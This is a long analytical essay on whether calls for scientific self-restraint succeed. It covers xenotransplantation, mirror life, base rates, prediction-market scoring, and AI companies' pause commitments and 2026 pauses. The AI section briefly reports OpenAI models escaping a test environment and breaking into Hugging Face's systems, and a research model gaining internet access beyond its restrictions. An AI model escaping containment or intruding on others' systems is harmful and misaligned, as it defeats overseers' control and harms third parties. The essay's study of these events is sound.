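Xenotransplantation is the transplanting of animal organs, tissues or cells into people. It might relieve the shortage of human organs, but it might also let an animal virus infect a patient and spread to others. *Uncertainty in xenotransplantation* (Bach, Fishman and colleagues, 1998) called for a moratorium on all such transplants.

Fritz Bach was an insider. According to The Pharma Letter's *Moratorium In Xenotransplantation Urged* (1998), he did research on xenotransplantation at Harvard and consulted for the drug company Novartis. The call for a moratorium coincided with a two-day NIH meeting on federal policy for such transplants. Lisa Seachrist, reporting for BioWorld, described how vaccination protects the population at some risk to individuals, whereas xenotransplantation may help an individual while putting the population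 at risk. Bach and his co-authors therefore wanted the public to help decide whether it should go ahead, and a national body to manage it if it did.

Daniel Salomon, a researcher at the Scripps Research Institute who spoke on a panel at the meeting, told Seachrist that he agreed with everything in the paper "except the conclusion". Later that year *Nature Medicine* published an exchange of letters titled *Xenotransplantation-caution, but no moratorium* (Sachs, Colvin and colleagues, 1998), in which four of the call's authors took part. The federal meeting was about tightening control over the transplants, and the United States later regulated the field without halting it altogether.

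Salomon accepted the call's account of the risk but still saw no need to stop, so a survey of scientists' worries could have misled a forecaster. Insiders and prominent sponsors backed the call, which followed recent advances in genetic engineering and set a condition for ending the halt. But it was not narrow, and companies had money at stake. These differences may explain why it failed where the Berg letter succeeded, as may the patients waiting for organs, who had no counterpart in 1974.

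### Mirror life, from 1992 to 2026

The warning against mirror life is the best example of scientists changing course without an accident to prompt them. Mirror life is hypothetical life built from mirror images of the molecules in all known organisms. Immune systems, antibiotics and natural predators might not stop mirror bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals, crops and the wild.

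Scientists first raised the danger in *Science* in 1992, and urged anyone planning to build mirror organisms to consider it in detail before starting. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that major funders still treated mirror cells as an interesting challenge. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to think up exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria emerged as a strong candidate, according to Stephen Ornes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Two grants followed that year, together worth nearly $4 million according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), for projects that aimed to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. At that point the obvious forecast was that scientists would go on ignoring the 1992 warning.

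The change began partly outside the field. Ornes reports that someone in the biosecurity group at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, suggested looking into the risks. In 2019 the organisation began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to work on biosecurity, including mirror life. Most scientists who had thought about mirror life had assumed it would be harmless because it would barely interact with ordinary organisms. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world* (2024), many of those working towards creating mirror life signed the public warning after discussing the risks in more depth. Like Berg in 1971, they had changed their minds rather than disclosed a view they already held.

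In December 2024, 38 prominent scientists warned about mirror bacteria. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, write that they knew of nobody still trying to make such bacteria, and that Germany's biological safety committee examined the scientists' analysis and supported its key findings. Several American funders said they would not pay for such work. At a 2025 conference named after Asilomar, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks.

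Not all scientists agreed. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would compete badly with natural ones and were unlikely to survive well (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). He also doubted the value of raising an alarm so far in advance.

A formal halt has been slower to come. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but in February 2026 Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not adopted one. Britain's main public research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research with "potential misuse risk".

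In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). In its brief, summarised by United Nations University, the board asked for clear red lines and perhaps a global forum to set them. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) still explained the basic science for officials who might be new to the subject.

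Scientists give up little at present by not pursuing mirror life. Nobody can make it yet, and estimates put it ten to thirty years away. Cuéllar and colleagues think a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might shorten that time. They think mirror life's clearest potential benefit is producing mirror molecules for medicine, which chemists can already make in other ways. Under the definition used here, a self-restraint norm concerns feasible work, so the norm against mirror bacteria has not yet been fully tested.

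The disagreements are over work that scientists can do now or may do soon. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that builds proteins, would make it easier to manufacture mirror molecules but would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, though he could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. A forecaster could be fairly confident that leading scientists will keep opposing mirror bacteria, but much less confident that they will agree not to make mirror ribosomes.

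Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some scientists may try to create mirror life anyway, because they reject the concerns or think they can control the risks. He Jiankui's trial is a reason to take that warning seriously. Kalra and colleagues also expect few reliable early signs that anyone is close to succeeding.

### Where the signs misled

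Other calls have had little effect. In October 2015 a UNESCO panel of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and government ministers asked for a halt to germline editing, as Genetic Literacy Project's *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing* (2015) reported. Research on human embryos continued, and He Jiankui went ahead with his trial. In 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause for six months, and none of the leading ones did.

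The next table lists any counterexamples found for each sign. "Restraint" here includes halts to research, the physicists' censorship, and the decision by scientists and funders not to pursue mirror life.

| Sign | Sign present, but little or no restraint followed | Restraint without the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm raised by insiders | Fission, 1939; xenotransplantation, 1998 | No clear example here |
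| Recent accident or technical leap | Fission, 1939; xenotransplantation, 1998 | Mirror life, 2024 |
| Earlier smaller meeting or pause | Germline editing, 2019 | Mirror life, 2024 (the 2019 meeting had favoured the work) |
| Prominent sponsors | Xenotransplantation, 1998; germline editing, 2019 | No clear example here |
| Narrow request with an end condition | Fission, 1939; germline editing, 2019 | Gain-of-function research, 2014 |
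| Funder able to enforce it | Mirror life, 1992 to 2019 | Fission, 1940 |
| Little money at stake | Mirror life, 1992 to 2019; germline editing, 2019 | No clear example here |

Every sign failed at least once, so none guarantees a halt. The gaps in the last column are weaker evidence. Restraint might require insiders, prominent sponsors and low stakes, or there might just be too few cases to include an exception. The table also cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because the contrasting cases are a small selection that deliberately includes failures.

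### What the catalogues count

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a set of comparable cases. Here it would be the share of alarms about a line of research that lead to restraint within, say, two years. Three existing collections seem like possible sources for this rate.

The largest collection of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or left unbuilt is by the researcher Matthijs Maas, who describes part of it in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). It includes nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons, an early Soviet internet and a ten-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller proposed. Because Maas chose cases in which development stopped or stalled, his examples cannot show how many warning signs were not followed by restraint.

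Many of Maas's examples also have little to do with a self-restraint norm. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Governments dropped other projects because of cost or infighting, and Maas finds genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only a few cases. He warns that motives are hard to determine and that his survey may undercount cases, since abandoned plans often leave little trace.

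A total is available for one of his examples, nuclear weapons programmes. States undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 of them and abandoned most. But a government giving up a weapon under diplomatic pressure is weak evidence of whether biologists will heed a letter in *Science*.

Maas also concludes that the record of restraint is better than people at the time often expected. If he is right, this would matter a great deal for forecasting, but his essay does not support the claim with dated forecasts.

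Hank Greely of Stanford Law School made a much shorter list in 2015. He defined an "Asilomar" as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their own research until a meeting can sort out the issues. He began with one example and ended with at least two, plus several partial or possible ones. One possible example was a statement by 28 people involved in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, who wanted worldwide consensus before anyone sent messages to alien civilisations.

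Greely described his thoughts as very lightly researched. His definition requires a meeting as well as a call, so it leaves out calls that colleagues ignored from the start. He did not apply it strictly, since he counted the geoengineering conference despite finding no such call there. He concluded that a couple of examples could not show whether the process works.

AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) has the best design for this purpose because it selected efforts by their features instead of their results. It looked for efforts that addressed unfamiliar risks few eminent scientists worried about and that began at least fifteen years before the expected danger. The prediction had to be complicated, the remedy had to be useful for little else, and feedback had to be scarce.

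The page gives four examples, all about nuclear weapons. Three involve Szilard: his secret patent on the chain reaction, his campaign to withhold fission results, and the 1939 letter in which he and Albert Einstein suggested that the United States pursue atomic bombs. That letter was not a request for restraint. The fourth example is a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells. The page assesses how well each example fits the criteria but leaves open whether any succeeded.

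Combining the three collections would not produce a usable base rate, because they count different things. Someone would have to list alarms as they occur, before anyone knows the outcome, and follow each one for a fixed period. They would also have to decide what counts as a separate alarm and what counts as a success. The physicists' efforts of 1939 and 1940 are one success if treated as a single alarm, but one failure and one success if treated as two. Mirror life is a success if funders' refusals count as restraint, but a failure so far if only a formal moratorium counts.

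### What one sign is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why the missing failures matter. Suppose that restraint follows 5% of alarms, and that a particular sign, such as an earlier meeting of worried insiders, appears before 80% of the alarms that lead to restraint and 20% of those that do not.

Out of 1,000 alarms, 50 lead to restraint, and the sign appears before 40 of them. It also appears before 190 of the 950 that don't lead to restraint. That makes 230 alarms with the sign, so the probability that one of them leads to restraint is 40 ÷ 230, or about 17%.

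So the sign more than triples the probability of restraint, but someone who predicted restraint every time it appeared would be wrong about five times out of six. Without the sign, only 10 of 770 alarms, or about 1.3%, lead to restraint.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs, as these equally invented variations show.

| Alarms that lead to restraint | Sign appears before restraint | Sign appears when no restraint follows | Probability of restraint, given the sign |
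|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 80% | 50% | 8% |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 46% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% |

Histories of successful restraint provide evidence only for the second column, and three cases provide very little. A sign that comes before just 37% of halts would still appear in all three cases about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The first and third columns depend on alarms that came to nothing, which few people have had a reason to write about.

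Seeing several signs at once helps less than it seems to, because the signs in these cases tend to come together. Worried insiders hold meetings, invite prominent colleagues and draft narrow requests, as Berg did, so a forecaster who treats each as fresh evidence will count much of the same information several times. If a second sign were as informative as the first and completely independent of it, seeing both would raise the probability from 17% to about 46%, but the overlap makes the actual increase smaller.

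## Were the pauses and reversals at AI companies foreseen?

Few forecasters expected an AI company to stop any of its work in 2026. They had also thought a pause very unlikely in 2024 and 2025, and none came. In June 2026, traders on a prediction market gave a 10% to 13% chance that any of four leading companies would pause research for safety reasons before 2027. Two months later, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed such a pause. But a short pause at one company falls far short of an industry-wide norm of self-restraint, and in late 2026 the leading companies still had no agreed rule about when to stop.

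### Promises to stop, 2019 to 2024

OpenAI held back the full version of its model GPT-2 as early as February 2019. GPT-2 could continue any passage of text, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk. The company published a small version at once and larger ones over the following months. In November it released the full model, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had restricted only the model's release, so no research stopped.

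The first prominent request for a halt came in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

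None of the leading laboratories stopped. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the letter, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in May 2023 that described AI as an extinction risk, but it asked for no restrictions. Like Daniel Salomon in the xenotransplantation debate, they accepted the warning but did not support a halt.

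An observer in March 2023 had good reason to expect that AI companies would not pause training in response to that month's open letter. The signers of the 1974 Berg letter included four of the scientists best placed to run the experiments it asked researchers to defer, but almost none of the people who would have had to stop training signed the 2023 letter.

Companies then began to promise that they would stop if their models became dangerous enough. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, was slightly softer, saying that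 the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in those circumstances.

AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* records that OpenAI described its plans for a similar document, the Preparedness Framework, in October 2023. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pause development of any model that reached the "Critical" level of risk, to allow time to work out further safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves.

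Berg's colleagues had stopped work before naming a condition for starting again, whereas the AI companies kept working and named a condition for stopping. Their promises required little of them until a model came near a threshold, so an observer in 2024 could learn very little from those promises about what a company would do when its model reached one.

### Forecasts before 2026, and how to score them

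Metaculus had several questions about AI pauses. In September 2023 it opened one on whether three leading companies would pause models before 2025, which resolved as No for all three. In March 2024 it opened *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), on whether any of these companies would announce a pause of "all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons" before 2026. At one point in 2025, 85 forecasters gave this a combined probability of 2.5%. By October the probability had fallen to 0.1%, and none of them made such an announcement.

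In May 2023, Metaculus opened *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), which asked whether at least three companies would jointly commit to constraining their AI's capabilities before 2026. Forecasters gave this a 0.5% chance in late 2025, and Metaculus resolved it as No.

The most revealing of these forecasts came from Metaculus, which asked 28 forecasters whether a developer would pause the training of a language model because of a dangerous capability. They gave a 3% chance if some model first passed a test of autonomous replication (the ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help), and 1% if none did. No model passed in time, so the 3% forecast could not be checked. But it shows that the forecasters doubted a company would stop even after a model had crossed a recognised danger threshold, so their low estimates did not just reflect a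 belief that danger was far off.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how good such forecasts were. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Brier scores run from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. A 5% forecast of something that happens scores (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90. Metaculus forecasters gave a 2.5% chance to a pause before 2026, which did not happen, so their forecast scored (0.025 − 0)², or about 0.0006.

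Squaring the difference gives forecasters the best (lowest) score on average when they report their honest opinion. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 10% can expect a score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.090. One who says 1% can expect about 0.098, and one who says 30% can expect 0.130.

One score proves little, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. The excellent scores for 2024 and 2025 aren't strong evidence of skill either, because anyone who thought that companies never stop would have earned them.

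### Anthropic takes back its promise

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 and dropped the commitment to pause. That commitment had been a promise to act like A, the one of the ten laboratories that stops alone. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was reinforcing what had worked and improving the policy where necessary. An executive was blunter, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor). The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

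The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some of them concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless.

The Metaculus questions described above cannot be scored against this decision, because they covered whether companies would pause, not whether they would withdraw a promise to pause. That omission mattered because a company can weaken its restraint by editing a document, long before any training run tests that restraint. Someone who watched only for pauses would have missed the February 2026 decision.

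Another revision of the policy was easy to foresee. Anthropic had committed to updating it regularly and had issued three revisions since October 2024. It lists three more between April and May 2026. The content of the February revision was harder to predict, though there were hints. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Anyone who believed them had reason to doubt that a company's promise to slow down alone would last.

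### OpenAI stops some training

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signers included chief executives and chief scientists. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter had more than 1,200 signers by the next day.

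The signers asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to stop. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similar terms. It said a slowdown would likely be needed "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it was slowing work on an unreleased model called Astra because the model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this could be the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models for such a reason. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed several halts. The most important involved reinforcement learning, which trains a model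 by rewarding good results.

| Work that OpenAI stopped | Position on 18 August |
|---|---|
| Running its most advanced models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Stopped straight after the Hugging Face break-in, then resumed case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Paused for two weeks |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Still on hold, until OpenAI had more evidence that its models behaved as intended |
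| Many research tasks involving Astra | Still paused, until they met stricter security requirements |

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. That may be true of the safeguards as a whole, but OpenAI lists the break-in as one of two developments that prompted the changes, and the halt in the table's first row clearly resulted from it.

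The best forecast to test against these events comes from Kalshi, an exchange where a contract pays one dollar if an event happens, so a price of ten cents implies a probability of about 10%. The rules in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* cover a pause for safety reasons in developing or training any model, or in any other AI research, at xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* shows a price implying 10% on 3 June 2026. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* shows 13% in the same month.

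In an older forecast, from February 2025, traders on the play-money site Manifold gave a 16% chance that OpenAI would voluntarily pause research on new capabilities before 2027. The figure appears alongside *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question.

| Event forecast | Date of forecast | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
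|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company announces a pause of all training above a certain size before 2026 (Metaculus) | 2025 | 2.5% | No | 0.0006 |
| Three or more companies jointly commit to constrain capabilities before 2026 (Metaculus) | Late 2025 | 0.5% | No | Under 0.0001 |
| OpenAI voluntarily pauses capabilities research before 2027 (Manifold) | February 2025 | 16% | Yes, on a broad reading | 0.71 |
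| Any of four companies pauses research for safety reasons before 2027 (ClearMarket) | 3 June 2026 | 10% | Yes, by the wording | 0.81 |
| The same event (Solflare) | June 2026 | 13% | Yes, by the wording | 0.76 |

The last three scores are poor. By comparison, Metaculus forecasters gave a 30% chance to the birth of a gene-edited baby before 2020, which scored 0.49. But the Kalshi prices deserve less weight than their precision suggests. People had traded only four dollars' worth of the contract in the previous day, and because its settlement depended on reporting in the *New York Times*, they were partly betting on what the paper would print.

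The wording was also a problem. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* preserves a January 2026 comment in which a trader complained that companies "routinely pause development and delay the release of models over safety concerns". If the trader was right, anyone reading the question literally should have put the chance close to 100%. The low price suggests that most traders had in mind something more public and dramatic than an internal delay. OpenAI's pause was public, but they may not have been imagining two weeks without some kinds of training.

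Kalshi also barred employees of the four companies, and anyone else with inside information, from trading, so the price reflects what outsiders thought. In June, outsiders did not know the break-in was coming, but they could have allowed for the chance of one. A trader who thought there was a 50% chance of a serious incident by the end of the year, and who agreed with the price of 10%, must have thought that such an incident had at most a 20% chance of leading to a pause (0.10 ÷ 0.50).

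Metaculus forecasters had a similar view of a related question. In July 2026 they gave a 10% chance that the head of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet would publicly commit to specific limits on the autonomy of the company's AI before 2027, down from 22% the previous October. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?* lists "High-visibility incidents may prompt commitments" as a factor that raised the chance, so the forecasters had identified a plausible trigger but gave it little weight.

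By the end of July, a careful outsider had more evidence. OpenAI had promised in writing to pause at the Critical level, its models had just broken into another company, and its staff were signing a letter about slowing down. The evidence against a pause was also strong. Anthropic had withdrawn a similar promise five months earlier, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus on 30 July that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". The outsider could reasonably have put the probability of a pause by the end of the year at about one in three, though this is another rough estimate made in hindsight.

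The supposed consensus proved wrong within weeks, at least about a brief and partial halt. It did not account for the disadvantages of carrying on. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports his view and names four senior people in ethics and safety who had recently left.

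### A second pause and a shelved model

Astra went on sale within five weeks of the announcement that OpenAI was slowing it down. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold and said that its release required stronger safeguards. By 11 September, customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Someone who read the Preparedness Framework as a promise to pause would have been right, but the pause had to last only until OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough.

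That same day, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Nine days later, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November.

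Siddiqui's report gave readers good reason to think OpenAI might stop again. They would have expected a pause with competitors, because Altman had talked about one, but OpenAI stopped alone. No one could have predicted the date, because it depended on when a model would get past its restrictions.

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. This proposal was closer to a general rule than anything in the August announcement. On 23 October, three weeks after training resumed, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the offline environments OpenAI had built to contain its models.

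The two pauses don't show whether AI companies are better at ending a halt on time than US officials were after 2014. OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in August after it was over, and gave no date for restarting its largest planned run.

Also on 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. As with GPT-2, OpenAI withheld a finished model, so this was not a moratorium on research.

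OpenAI had given one useful clue in August, when it said that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A company that raises its standards and enforces them will eventually have a model that fails them, so a reader who believed the statement should have expected some delayed or cancelled release. Predicting which model, and in which month, would have required inside knowledge of test results. By late 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch was citing the decision as a reason to expect later releases from OpenAI, so at least one group of forecasters had begun to treat a company's safety rules as able to hold back a model.

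### One company's halt, or everyone's norm?

A norm of self-restraint requires a shared expectation, and the events of August are evidence that none existed. Anthropic said in a report on 14 August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios noted that Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public than OpenAI, and that neither company was stopping altogether.

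Anthropic's position had also shifted. In February it said it was dropping the promise because rivals would race ahead. In August OpenAI, a leading rival, slowed down, and Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The two reasons are compatible, and OpenAI's halt was too short and partial to show how Anthropic would respond to a longer one. But a forecaster who took the February explanation as complete and expected Anthropic to stop once a competitor did would have been wrong.

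Even so, Anthropic felt obliged to justify continuing, which Finnemore and Sikkink would count as weak evidence of a norm. The companies that ignored the open letter in 2023 faced much less pressure to explain themselves.

The leading companies also all talk about "pacing" AI development, but the word covers very different things, as "curtailed" did for virologists in 2014. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said it meant giving companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. On that definition, a company confident in its safeguards can claim to be pacing itself without stopping anything.

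OpenAI has since said it will work with other developers on voluntary standards and argue internationally for agreed ways of "determining when and how development should slow or stop". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers and for government measures that change their incentives. Other companies have not yet halted development in response. A company that has just paused also has a commercial interest in persuading its rivals to do the same, which makes its sincerity hard to judge.

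Employees' private views may have moved further than company policy. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

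This is the kind of hidden doubt that Kuran thinks makes sudden change possible, and it became public before any industry-wide halt, so it can count as a warning sign. But "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Even a majority might not be enough to stop training, because they would still have to persuade the executives who decide.

### Forecasts in the autumn of 2026

By October, traders took a pause much more seriously. On 10 October, prices on Polymarket, another prediction market, implied a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) said that people had considered this scenario fringe just months before. A forecast of 40% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it does not, so it could not have scored as badly as the June prices.

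The change since June was larger than the difference between the two numbers. The Kalshi contract covered four companies, nearly seven months and almost any kind of research, and traders put the chance at about 10%. Polymarket's covered one company, three weeks and only training. If both markets had defined "pause" in the same way, Polymarket's narrower event should have been much less likely. Traders had probably learned from OpenAI's two halts that companies sometimes stop, though they may also have been reacting to rumours about Anthropic or expecting a broad definition of a pause.

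Forecasts about Anthropic do not cover the industry as a whole. The Metaculus question on a joint commitment closed at the end of 2025, seven months before employees published *Pacing the Frontier*. A Manifold question on whether an international pause on training will be in effect on 1 January 2028 is still open. Traders put the probability at 5% in February 2025, but that was before all the 2026 events described above, so the figure is a poor guide to what people expect now.

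All the leading developers could stop in October only if Anthropic did, so anyone who accepted Polymarket's 40% for Anthropic had to put the chance of an industry-wide halt that month at 40% or less. A sensible figure would have been far lower, since OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models only nine days earlier.

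## How far do the biology cases carry over to AI developers?

AI development in 2026 resembles the recombinant DNA research of 1974 more closely than it did ten years ago, because prominent researchers are now worried and the dangers no longer look distant. But the conditions that could sustain a halt are still very different. Molecular biologists depended on their colleagues' good opinion and got most of their money from one funder, while AI companies depend on investors and customers and have rivals abroad. The biology cases are therefore a better guide to what a halt in AI would look like than to when it would start or how long it would last.

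### Grace's comparison, updated

Grace studied Asilomar to find out whether efforts to prepare for dangerous AI were unrealistically ambitious. She chose six features after talking to Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who thought those features made such efforts look unpromising. The last column of the table updates her comparison.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA, according to Grace | AI in 2015, according to Grace | AI in late 2026 |
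|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar risk | Partly: mutants and introduced species were precedents | Yes, more so | Yes, though there are now incidents to study |
| Few eminent scientists concerned | No | Yes, more than for recombinant DNA | No |
| Complicated prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remedy useful for little else | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety | Varied | Varied |
| Little feedback on whether efforts work | Yes | Yes | Somewhat less, because of the incidents |
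| Action fifteen years or more ahead | No | Yes | Mostly no |

AI has changed most on the two features where Grace found it least like recombinant DNA. In 2015 she wrote that AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk. By 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of computing's Turing Award, had signed the statement on extinction risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of whom gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophic outcome.

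Baltimore told Grace that people at Asilomar spent little time on dangers more than five years away because they were busy with what was already possible. OpenAI's halts in 2026 also concerned models it already had.

A forecaster can therefore take Asilomar more seriously as a precedent than Grace could. However, some of the 1974 signatories could stop the work themselves, while Hinton and Bengio cannot because they do not run AI companies.

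### Few companies, much more money

The astronomer Martin Rees, then president of the Royal Society, doubted that scientists could repeat the 1974 moratorium. Physics Today's *Martin Rees* (2006) quotes him as saying a voluntary halt "will be harder to achieve today", because the academic community had grown and commercial pressure had intensified competition. He also thought any consensus had to be worldwide, since the most dynamic researchers and companies would leave a country that imposed rules alone.

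Biologists have since restrained themselves at least twice, when flu researchers paused in 2012 and when scientists turned against mirror life in 2024. Both groups were small and had little revenue at stake, so these cases do not contradict Rees's reasons.

His point about numbers applies less to AI, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Their executives could in principle agree to halt in a few calls, as Berg and Pollack might have done for their field before splicing became easy. But a single refusal would also matter more, as Joliot's did in 1939. Outsiders would probably get little warning either way, since a few executives can decide in private, as officials did in 2014.

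Commercial pressure is a stronger reason to doubt the comparison. Scientists from Merck, General Electric and Searle attended Asilomar in 1975, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. But Berg told Grace that for the first five or ten years most corporate laboratories had nobody who understood the technology. They therefore had little to lose from a halt. AI companies lead the research and sell the results, so a halt can delay their next product.

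Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should agree on rules with the public early. Once corporate scientists dominate a field, he warned, "it will simply be too late". But he also told Grace that companies followed the recombinant DNA guidelines more closely than almost any university, partly because they could afford secure buildings.

This is good evidence that companies will accept costly safety rules, but weaker evidence that they will stop work, since a company with a secure building could carry on. OpenAI's pauses show that a company selling AI will sometimes stop, at least for a few weeks. Freedman argues that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it hadn't paused, which suggests that a company can have commercial reasons to stop as well as to continue.

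Baltimore told Grace that two large private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, agreed to follow NIH's directive on the guidelines, so almost every academic biologist had to obey. AI companies, by contrast, can look for other investors if one objects to their work. Nobody enforced the 1974 moratorium, so the lack of a powerful funder does not rule out a voluntary halt in AI, but it does make it harder to turn such a halt into lasting rules. A government could impose a halt by law, but the 2014 funding pause would then be a closer comparison than the Berg letter.

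### Rivals abroad and secrets at home

Molecular biologists in 1974 competed across borders, but their governments did not treat plasmid research as a contest for national power. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how American officials and companies have cited competition with China to argue against regulating AI. In February 2025, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A month later, OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

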